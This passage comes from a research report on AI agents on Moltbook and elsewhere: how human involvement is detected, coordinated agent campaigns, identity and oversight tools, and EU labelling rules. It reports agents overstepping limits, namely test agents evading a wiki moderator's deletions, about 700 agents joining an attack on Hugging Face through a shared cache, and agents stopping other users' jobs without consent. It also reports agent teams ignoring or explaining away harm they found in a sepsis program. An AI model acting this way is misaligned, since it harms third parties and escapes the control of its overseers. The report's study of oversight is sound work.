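This check is much weaker than it looks. The order of return reflects how quickly owners reacted, not who wrote the posts, because every agent needed its owner to log it in. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the three days after the restart and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before owners re-engaged, which contradicts the main claim. The 36.9% also differs from the 54.8% in the full data. Li acknowledges that the work took less than three weeks and may still contain errors.

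The outage can also make a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours while the site is down. Over 20 gaps, including the long one, the average is 6 hours, the standard deviation is 8.7 hours and the coefficient is 1.45. Li would classify this agent as human-influenced. (Li gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the dates in the methods section imply about 68, which would raise the coefficient to 1.9.) Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but does not mention removing the gap from the outage.

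That could produce much of the 87.7%. Agents that posted right after the restart were probably mostly older accounts whose records included the outage, while agents that joined later had no such gap.

### Other ways the timing method can err

An agent can wake on schedule without posting. If it posts on a fraction p of its visits, independently each time, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the undecided group. Skipped posts alone can't raise the coefficient above 1, but a change of schedule can, such as the cut in Moltbook's recommended interval in early February. For example, ten gaps of four hours followed by 100 gaps of half an hour give a coefficient of 1.23.

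*Autoreflection* (2026) lists more causes of irregular timing, including mentions that trigger an immediate reply, retries after the site limits an agent's requests, and a laptop shutting down. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their crawl. The median gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and often under one, so people were not typing the posts and comments.

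The method can also miss human direction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An agent can follow those rules on a perfectly regular schedule, and an owner may interrupt the schedule without influencing the content. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who ran OpenClaw agents found that most apparently autonomous actions involved a person, for example someone restarting a failed job.

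Daily rhythms are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and took this as indirect evidence that owners run most agents interactively. But many owners presumably turn off their computers at night, which also stops the agents on them, so agents acting on their own could produce the same pattern.

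Estimates of human involvement therefore vary widely. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) puts it at 15% to 20% of active posters, based on posting patterns and what profiles disclose. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) flagged 8.8% of its sample using signs such as long daily breaks and little activity at night. Li's threshold flagged 20.1% of the same sample, compared with 54.8% of Li's own data. Very regular posting is good evidence that a scheduler started each visit, but irregular posting is weak evidence of anything, and neither pattern shows who chose the words.

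### The invented religion and other famous episodes

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and molting. For each theme, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
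| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of these themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this result is close to what chance would produce, even if the timing categories were perfectly accurate. Only 15.3% of classified agents were clearly autonomous, and Li could classify only four of the themes' first authors. Four agents drawn at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), and at least three of the four would be irregular about 39% of the time.

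The falls in share could also plausibly be due to the token trade, which came to dominate Moltbook in early February. If token commands grew from nothing to 60% of posts, the share of every other subject would fall 2.5-fold even if agents wrote about it as often as before. Even cryptocurrency's share appears to fall in Li's data, presumably because a typical token command contains none of Li's keywords. The 7.2-fold drop in hostility to humans is too large for the token trade to explain and may well reflect a few owners losing interest.

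Crustafarianism began with a post on 29 January announcing that "63 Prophet seats remain". Li considers this deliberate absurdity typical of a human author, but a language model could easily write it too. A person may still have suggested the religion, since owners could dictate any post, but that wouldn't settle how it spread. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts in its community, and agents could have written many of them after reading earlier ones. Li's study makes it unsafe to cite the religion as something agents invented, but it doesn't show that a human invented it.

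### Accounts that probably shared an owner

The evidence is much better for a group of four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Li found that they wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps came from 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

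These accounts commented within seconds of each other, on average about 12 minutes after a post appeared. Independent agents watching the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other, but would rarely do so that late. Li was less sure that a single operator ran the accounts because the comments were unusually varied. However, comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar to each other (0.160) as comments from the same account (0.157), which is what one program posting under four names would produce.

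In Zhang and colleagues' data, three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site, all calls for agents to seek autonomy, with between 585,886 and 730,708 points each. Moltbook had no genuine audience of that size. Together, the timing, the shared targets and the implausible scores make it very likely that the accounts had a common operator.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such groups across the whole platform. Of 27,270 agents in its first nine days, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of four signs:

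- They posted the same text as another agent.
- They were active at the same times. The test divides the number of ten-minute windows in which both agents were active by the number in which either was, and flags a pair above 0.5. One pair shared 61 of 64 windows, a score of 0.95.
- They had numbered names. The largest family, coalition_node, had 141 members.
- They replied to their own posts.

These signs are all consistent with shared ownership, but some are much stronger evidence than others. A family of 141 numbered accounts almost certainly has one owner. However, 1,183 agents replied to their own posts, which isn't evidence of a second account. If none of them showed another sign, excluding them would leave a share of 9.4%. Identical text is also ambiguous. The most common example was a token command that 136 accounts posted 2,411 times, but such commands have a fixed format, so unrelated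 owners would have posted the same text. Only 20 agents showed three or more signs.

The true share could also be higher than 13.7%, because an owner who gives accounts unrelated names, different prompts and staggered schedules would avoid all four signs.

### When people set the goal and agents find the tactics

Human direction and coordination among agents can also occur together. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers compared three versions:

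- With only a common goal, the campaign agents did not know who else was taking part.
- With known teammates, their prompt listed the other nine.
- With joint decisions, they also reviewed their results every five steps and each proposed three tactics. A further agent combined the proposals into a list of five for everyone to follow.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint decisions | Ordinary users |
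| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-shares that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as deciding together. The results for agents that did not know their teammates seem more important for detecting such campaigns. These agents already wrote very similar posts and mostly re-shared each other's, probably because they had the same instructions and were the only ones promoting the hashtag. Most of the similarity in wording therefore requires no coordination beyond the shared prompt.

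The later increases are also hard to interpret. The main text says agents received no explicit guidance on coordinating, but the appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Each version ran only three times, so the smaller differences in re-shares are uncertain.

Still, nobody told the agents which posts to amplify or how to divide the work. In the version where they made decisions jointly, they chose tactics such as boosting posts that were already doing well. An investigator of a real campaign like this might find no script or chain of commands, even though a person had chosen the goal and would be responsible for it.

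*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes a more capable version. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. This variation can make swarms harder to detect, because most methods look for accounts too similar to be independent. Genuine grassroots campaigns can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a stricter detector would flag more real people.

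The swarm is a projection, and the paper presents its harms as conditional. Documented campaigns are still much closer to ordinary human operations. In one that OpenAI investigated, the operators used the company's models for tasks such as translating messages, some of which seemed to discuss when to post and who would be paid. The campaign was active on several platforms but drew little authentic engagement. People planned it and used AI as a tool, whereas agents in a swarm would work out most of the tactics themselves.

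### Evidence for coordination that nobody designed

Three kinds of evidence together would make a convincing case outside the laboratory: the agents' full instructions, a record of what each agent read, and a comparison with identical agents that could not see each other's text. The comparison matters most because it holds the model and the prompt constant.

A laboratory experiment by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, shows what such a comparison looks like. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem:

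1. One agent had to add the digits of 861298 and multiply the result by a number it did not have.
2. Another had to add the digits of 659838, which gave that missing number.
3. Each saved its own result, 34 and 39, in the notes.
4. Both looked at the notes again, found the other's result and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

When the agents shared notes, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private notes and everything else unchanged, they succeeded in none, so access to each other's notes caused the success. The behaviour also depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's notes fell from 50 to 1.

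An agent can read another agent's notes without coordinating with it. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. One read the other's number, decided it was wrong and ignored it.

The German wiki that OpenAI's test agents used in June 2026 is the closest case outside the laboratory. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by agents. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the episode, told TechSpot it was "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". The agents also responded to new information that they could not have gotten in advance from a shared model or a common prompt. One posted a technical workaround, and another reported using it 14 minutes later. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

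It is less clear how much of the wider pattern came from interaction. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents copied the choice of page, the style of names and the wording of reports, which made each page internally consistent but different from the others. This suggests local copying, since a single prompt would tend to make all the pages alike. However, different pages may also have attracted agents with different test questions.

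*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje 2026) gives reasons for caution in inferring that agents copied one another. Reporting formats converged within a day, but the format that spread used terms every agent already had from its test prompt. Four naming schemes that agents proposed themselves failed within hours. In the wiki's request log, 40.2% of newcomers who adopted the shared labels had earlier requested pages containing them, compared with 31.7% of newcomers who did not adopt them. Lütje first took this difference as evidence that the labels spread from agent to agent, but withdrew the claim because agents chose which pages to open and the log does not record what they received.

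Lütje also found no reliable link between coordination and progress on the test, though the measure was incomplete. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents coordinated in the 2026 incidents but hardly at all on Moltbook because the incidents involved a shared task with real stakes. If so, the coordination on the wiki also stemmed partly from a goal people set, since OpenAI gave the agents their test, but the agents found the channel and the tactics themselves.

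A second incident took place in July 2026 inside OpenAI's test environments. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which counted roughly 1,200 agents using a shared software cache as a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lütje, OpenAI reported that such communication usually began with agents saving notes for themselves, much as in the arithmetic experiment.

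These incidents are strong evidence that agents can coordinate when nobody intended it. No study of them has all three kinds of evidence, and studies of Moltbook have even less, because thousands of owners give its agents private instructions. Volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 other websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but they cannot tell who ran most of those agents. OpenAI is in the best position to settle the question for the wiki. It could rerun the test with two sealed copies of the site, one that all the agents share and one that shows each agent only its own edits.

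## What human overseers can see and change

OpenAI holds the prompts and records of its own test agents, but overseers of open platforms usually have only part of this information. A forum's operator has the accounts, posts and votes. An agent's owner has that agent's instructions and memory files, and the company behind the model may have the text that passes through it. Overseers have to combine these partial views to know who is acting, notice harmful patterns, assign responsibility and intervene.

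Human overseers can currently recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised, and they can take a whole platform offline. Harm that comes from many individually acceptable actions is much harder to notice, and often no person or agent is responsible for preventing it.

### Signed requests

A website normally identifies an agent by the name it gives and by its network address. Anyone can use the same name, and a cloud company may rent the same addresses to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a more reliable method. Their draft internet standard works as follows:

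1. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log, limit or block requests under that address.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the action. By default it also doesn't cover the content of a post, so a forum that wants to tie a text to an agent has to ask for a signature that covers the text.

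The system depends on both sides adopting it voluntarily. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent and Google is experimenting with signatures, while Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and the hosting company Vercel can check them. Meunier and Major stress that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so a site that refused everything unsigned would turn away nearly all its human visitors.

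An operator could also publish a description of its agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a file that lists the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The operator writes this description, so it is not independent evidence, but a website can compare it with what the agent does.

### Telling one agent from its copies

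One web address may represent a company with millions of agents. A model's version number doesn't identify an individual agent either, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls it a partial identifier because every agent from the same release shares it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identifier linked to the person or organisation it acts for. Investigators could then tell which of several identical agents took a particular action.

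*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls for a protocol that lets an affected party report an interaction to the responsible vendor. The vendor then traces it to the run that caused it, so the public doesn't need access to that link. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this would help. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its own tests. They identified the source only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify the vendor from the traffic and ask it to step in.

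The designs differ in who can learn an owner's identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement and tie each agent to a verified sponsor. By contrast, it describes a Chinese national system that hides the owner's identity from every business involved and reveals it only to a legally authorised body. The Chinese system protects owners from companies, but how well it protects them from the state depends on the courts.

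None of these methods is mature yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, was still asking organisations how they identify and audit agents.

### Proof that a person is involved

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a credential that lets users prove to a website that they are real people without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such credentials, describes three parties: an issuer that checks that someone is a real person, the user who receives the credential, and a service provider that accepts it. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the user's identity private by establishing that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it.

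If each person can get only one credential, a platform can limit accounts per person without collecting names. On Moltbook, where about 17,000 owners had 1.5 million accounts, such a limit would have applied to each owner rather than each account.

A proof-of-personhood credential doesn't show that a person wrote a particular post. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, now offers a toolkit that lets them delegate their proof of personhood to agents. A delegated credential can help a platform limit accounts without helping a corpus builder separate human writing from AI text.

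| Method | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Who must adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed requests | The web address whose key signed the request | The owner, the purpose and often the author of the text | Agent operators and websites |
| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted and, on request, for whom | Who chose the words | Vendors and platforms |
| Personhood credentials | That a real person is involved | Whether the person or an agent acted | Issuers, users and platforms |

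### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest current labelling duties, in Article 50. Its July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Article 50 took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives these dates:

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
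| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers, who use a system professionally | 2 August 2026 |

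Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The marks could help corpus builders, since detectors miss much AI text.

Several exemptions matter for agents. Providers don't have to mark output that passes only between machines and never reaches people. Messages between two agents privately arranging a purchase would probably qualify, but Moltbook posts probably would not, because people can read them. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby is not a deployer, so has no duty to label its posts. Text on public matters needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it, though a spelling check isn't enough.

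An agent may be unable to determine whether it is writing to a person. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines would require the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the final guidelines of 20 July cover any agent capable of interacting with people, and that neither a notice in the terms of use nor the phrase "I am a digital assistant" is sufficient.

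It is less clear whether an agent's votes need a label. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the rules took effect, argues that the rules likely cover agents' web requests and browser actions, since people could mistake synthetic likes for human opinion. The Commission's answers discuss text, images, audio and video, but not votes. GovAI also warns that people may learn little from labels once most content comes from AI. On Moltbook, for example, it would be more useful to know which posts came from agents with the same owner.

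### What reviewers can catch in a sample

Moltbook's eight-month archive holds about 23.8 million posts and comments. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take about 198,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people, so reviewers have to sample.

If a share q of the items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n items contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is roughly 3/q when q is small.

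| Harmful share | Sample needed | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2,500 hours |

The platform's size hardly affects how many items reviewers need to sample, provided the sample is a small part of the platform. Reviewers could use the same sample size, 2,995 items, to check either Moltbook or a network of two billion agents for a problem that affects one item in 1,000.

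But they would find only about three examples. At that rate, Moltbook's archive would contain 23,800 harmful items. If two billion agents each published one item a day, two million of those items would be harmful. A sample can show that a problem exists and roughly how common it is, but reviewing it leaves nearly all the harmful items in place.

Software can reduce how much human reviewers have to read. Suppose a platform receives 50,000 items a day, 50 of them harmful, and a program catches 90% of the harmful items while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 545 items. At 30 seconds each, reviewers can read those in about four and a half hours, while reading all 50,000 would take 417 hours. Only about 8% of the flagged items are harmful, so people still have to check them.

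Reviewing a random sample works when the harm is visible in a single item. If ten of the day's 50,000 items belong to a coordinated campaign and each looks harmless on its own, reviewers who read 3,000 random items have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, but only a 12% chance of seeing two or more. They would need to see at least two to notice a connection, and might still miss it among thousands of other posts.

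Showing reviewers related items together would be better. Mukherjee and colleagues counted bursts of activity on Moltbook that averaged about 180 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 15 hours a day. Many would be coincidences, but reviewers would at least see the posts side by side.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Even a perfect check of every agent can miss a problem in the group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss new problems that arise when advanced agents interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

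- Miscoordination means that agents fail to work together although their goals are compatible.
- Conflict means that agents with different goals harm each other or the people they serve.
- Collusion means that agents cooperate when other people need them to compete or to check each other.

A group can fail in any of these ways even if none of its members is faulty. The report's cases of collusion include algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations. A program that raises its own station's profit may do what its owner wants, while drivers pay more everywhere.

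*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes an experiment that separates individual behaviour from the group's result. In each of 24 groups of nine, each agent could send a request to A, send one to B, or wait. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one condition, all members of a group saw the same random number in their prompts. In another, the researchers rearranged the same prompts so that each member of a group saw a different number.

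Agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when it did not. Nine groups whose members had different numbers completed all their jobs because those members made a suitable mix of choices.

A group's success can depend heavily on the mixture of choices within it. If every agent independently chose A 74% of the time and B the rest of the time, about 54% of groups would succeed. If all members of a group always made the same choice, no group would succeed, even though A's overall share could still be 74%. An overseer who checked the agents one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

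### When nobody owns the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of AI agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal.

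The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that met the budget could treat at most 14 patients and so catch at most half the cases. Catching 95% required treating at least 27, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

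In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, who could not message each other. Five of Anthropic's Claude models took the test, with about 30 runs for each model and setup. The teams' programs caught fewer cases by:

- 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model
- 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6
- 5 points with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6

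Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

The next table shows each setup's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column shows that advantage after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

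| Setup | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out the system's requirements, before dividing the work. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably helped by making their decisions more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable fix.

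Other plausible fixes did not reliably help, including review by other coders, review with explicit safety instructions, and a rule that coders report concerns to the manager. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. Safety seems to depend on one particular agent having both the duty to check the whole system and the power to change it.

The adjustment alone doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because more careful runs might both test more and make safer decisions. The success of the safety lead is stronger evidence, since the researchers chose which teams had one. The explanation worked less well in a second task, which was recommending news articles. There, it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

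A higher safety score also meant a higher cost by design, and a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance. But overseers can't predict which balance a team will choose by testing one agent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, three points, on the news task. Teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

### One agent for each user or one for everyone

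Appointing a safety lead is easiest when one organisation runs the whole team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the harder case, where each agent serves a different user. It compared such teams with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings where users had to share something.

| What users shared | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
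| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A budget for computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

These results are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message each other. In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals, restaurant reservations and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

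The reasons differed between settings:

- With the computing budget, many agents in larger teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.
- In the clinic, agents often had the facts but did not act on them. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, some Opus 5 agent had all of it by the end in 80% of the cases the team missed.
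- With group orders, agents often confirmed an order before reading their messages. The request had been sent to the agent that confirmed the order in at least 94% of cases, but was in that agent's input at that moment in only 47% to 67%.

No single fix worked everywhere. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead confirm group orders did little. In reruns of failed Opus 5 orders, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% with no change. Blocking confirmation until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's score with the original instructions.

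Some agents also pursued their own user's interests at others' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. The researchers used another model to judge whether there was consent, and did not check its judgments against human ones.

Paliskara and colleagues point out that a system that arises on its own may have no lead. The operator of an open platform can still build some rules into the software. For example, a check for unread messages applies to every agent without anyone persuading thousands of owners to add it.

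Moltbook's terms hold owners responsible for their agents, but an owner can't see or change what other people's agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approver, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. It also recommends logging each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results. When no single owner could have prevented a harm, the platform's operator is probably the only party that can act.

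### Three hours in Moltbook's database

On 31 January 2026, researchers at Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally safe to publish because access rules limit what it can do, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Anyone with the key could read:

- login tokens for 1.5 million agents, each of which gave full control of an account
- about 35,000 email addresses
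- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing keys for OpenAI's services

They could also edit any post, so readers could not be sure that an agent had written the posts under its name. Votes and karma were also in doubt.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook secured the login tokens at 23:29. But Wiz's researchers then found they could still change live posts. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

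The case helps to compare four ways of intervening:

| Intervention | What it could do during the exposure | What it could not do | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limits | Slow down mass posting | Stop a few damaging edits | Busy, useful agents have to wait |
| Ranking changes | Show suspect posts to fewer agents | Remove them from the site | Honest authors may lose readers |
| Removal | Take down forged posts | Erase copies that agents had saved | Mistakes remove legitimate posts |
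| Shutdown | Stop all reading and writing on the site | Cancel leaked keys for other services | Everyone loses the service |

A rate limit should apply to owners rather than accounts, because one owner can run many accounts. A limit of one post every half hour would allow three million posts an hour if it applied to each of 1.5 million accounts, but only 34,000 if it applied to each of 17,000 owners.

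Ranking changes are easy to reverse. If visibility guides agents' choices as strongly as it did on the German wiki, demoting a post could greatly reduce its influence. During the exposure, however, a vote-based ranking would have been unreliable because outsiders might have changed the votes. A chronological feed would at least not have depended on them.

Removing a post works best before many agents have read it. If an agent has saved a harmful instruction from the post in its memory, deleting the post doesn't delete that copy. To warn the owners of affected agents, the operator would need a record of which agents had fetched the post.

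An operator has a strong case for shutting a site down temporarily when someone may have stolen every login token. Moltbook went offline and then forced new logins, which could make stolen tokens useless, but the key holders and OpenAI still had to deal with the leaked OpenAI keys. Closing a forum also doesn't stop its agents, which run on their owners' computers and can continue elsewhere.

The operator can also change the instructions that agents fetch on a schedule, as Moltbook did in March, when daily posts fell by nearly half. This is a much gentler way to reduce volume than a shutdown, but it works only on agents that follow the instructions.

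### The costs of closer oversight

Records that help overseers, such as the email addresses in Moltbook's database, can also harm the people they identify. A full log of agents' messages and intermediate results would be even more sensitive, because people give personal assistants their calendars, purchases and medical details. Tracing on request reduces this risk because websites don't have to store the names of agents' owners. Meunier and Major similarly advise against tying a signing key to a particular person, because websites could use the key to track them.

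A ban on anonymous agents would also affect people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone who uses an agent to ask about an illness or report an employer. Personhood credentials would protect these people better than public registration, as long as the issuer cannot track where the credentials are used. But some people will not want to scan their irises for a credential, or will have no access to an issuer they trust.

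Strict rules are easier for large companies to meet than for someone running an agent at home, and could drive away harmless agents, including those whose owners work to keep the agents' writing varied. Replacing many personal agents with one shared agent would have avoided several failures in *Worse Together*, but the shared agent's operator would see everyone's requests and decide whose came first.

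These drawbacks seem easier to justify when an agent can do more damage. A website could let unsigned visitors read public pages but require a signature before an agent posts. It could ask for a traceable owner only when an agent tries to spend money or change other people's work.
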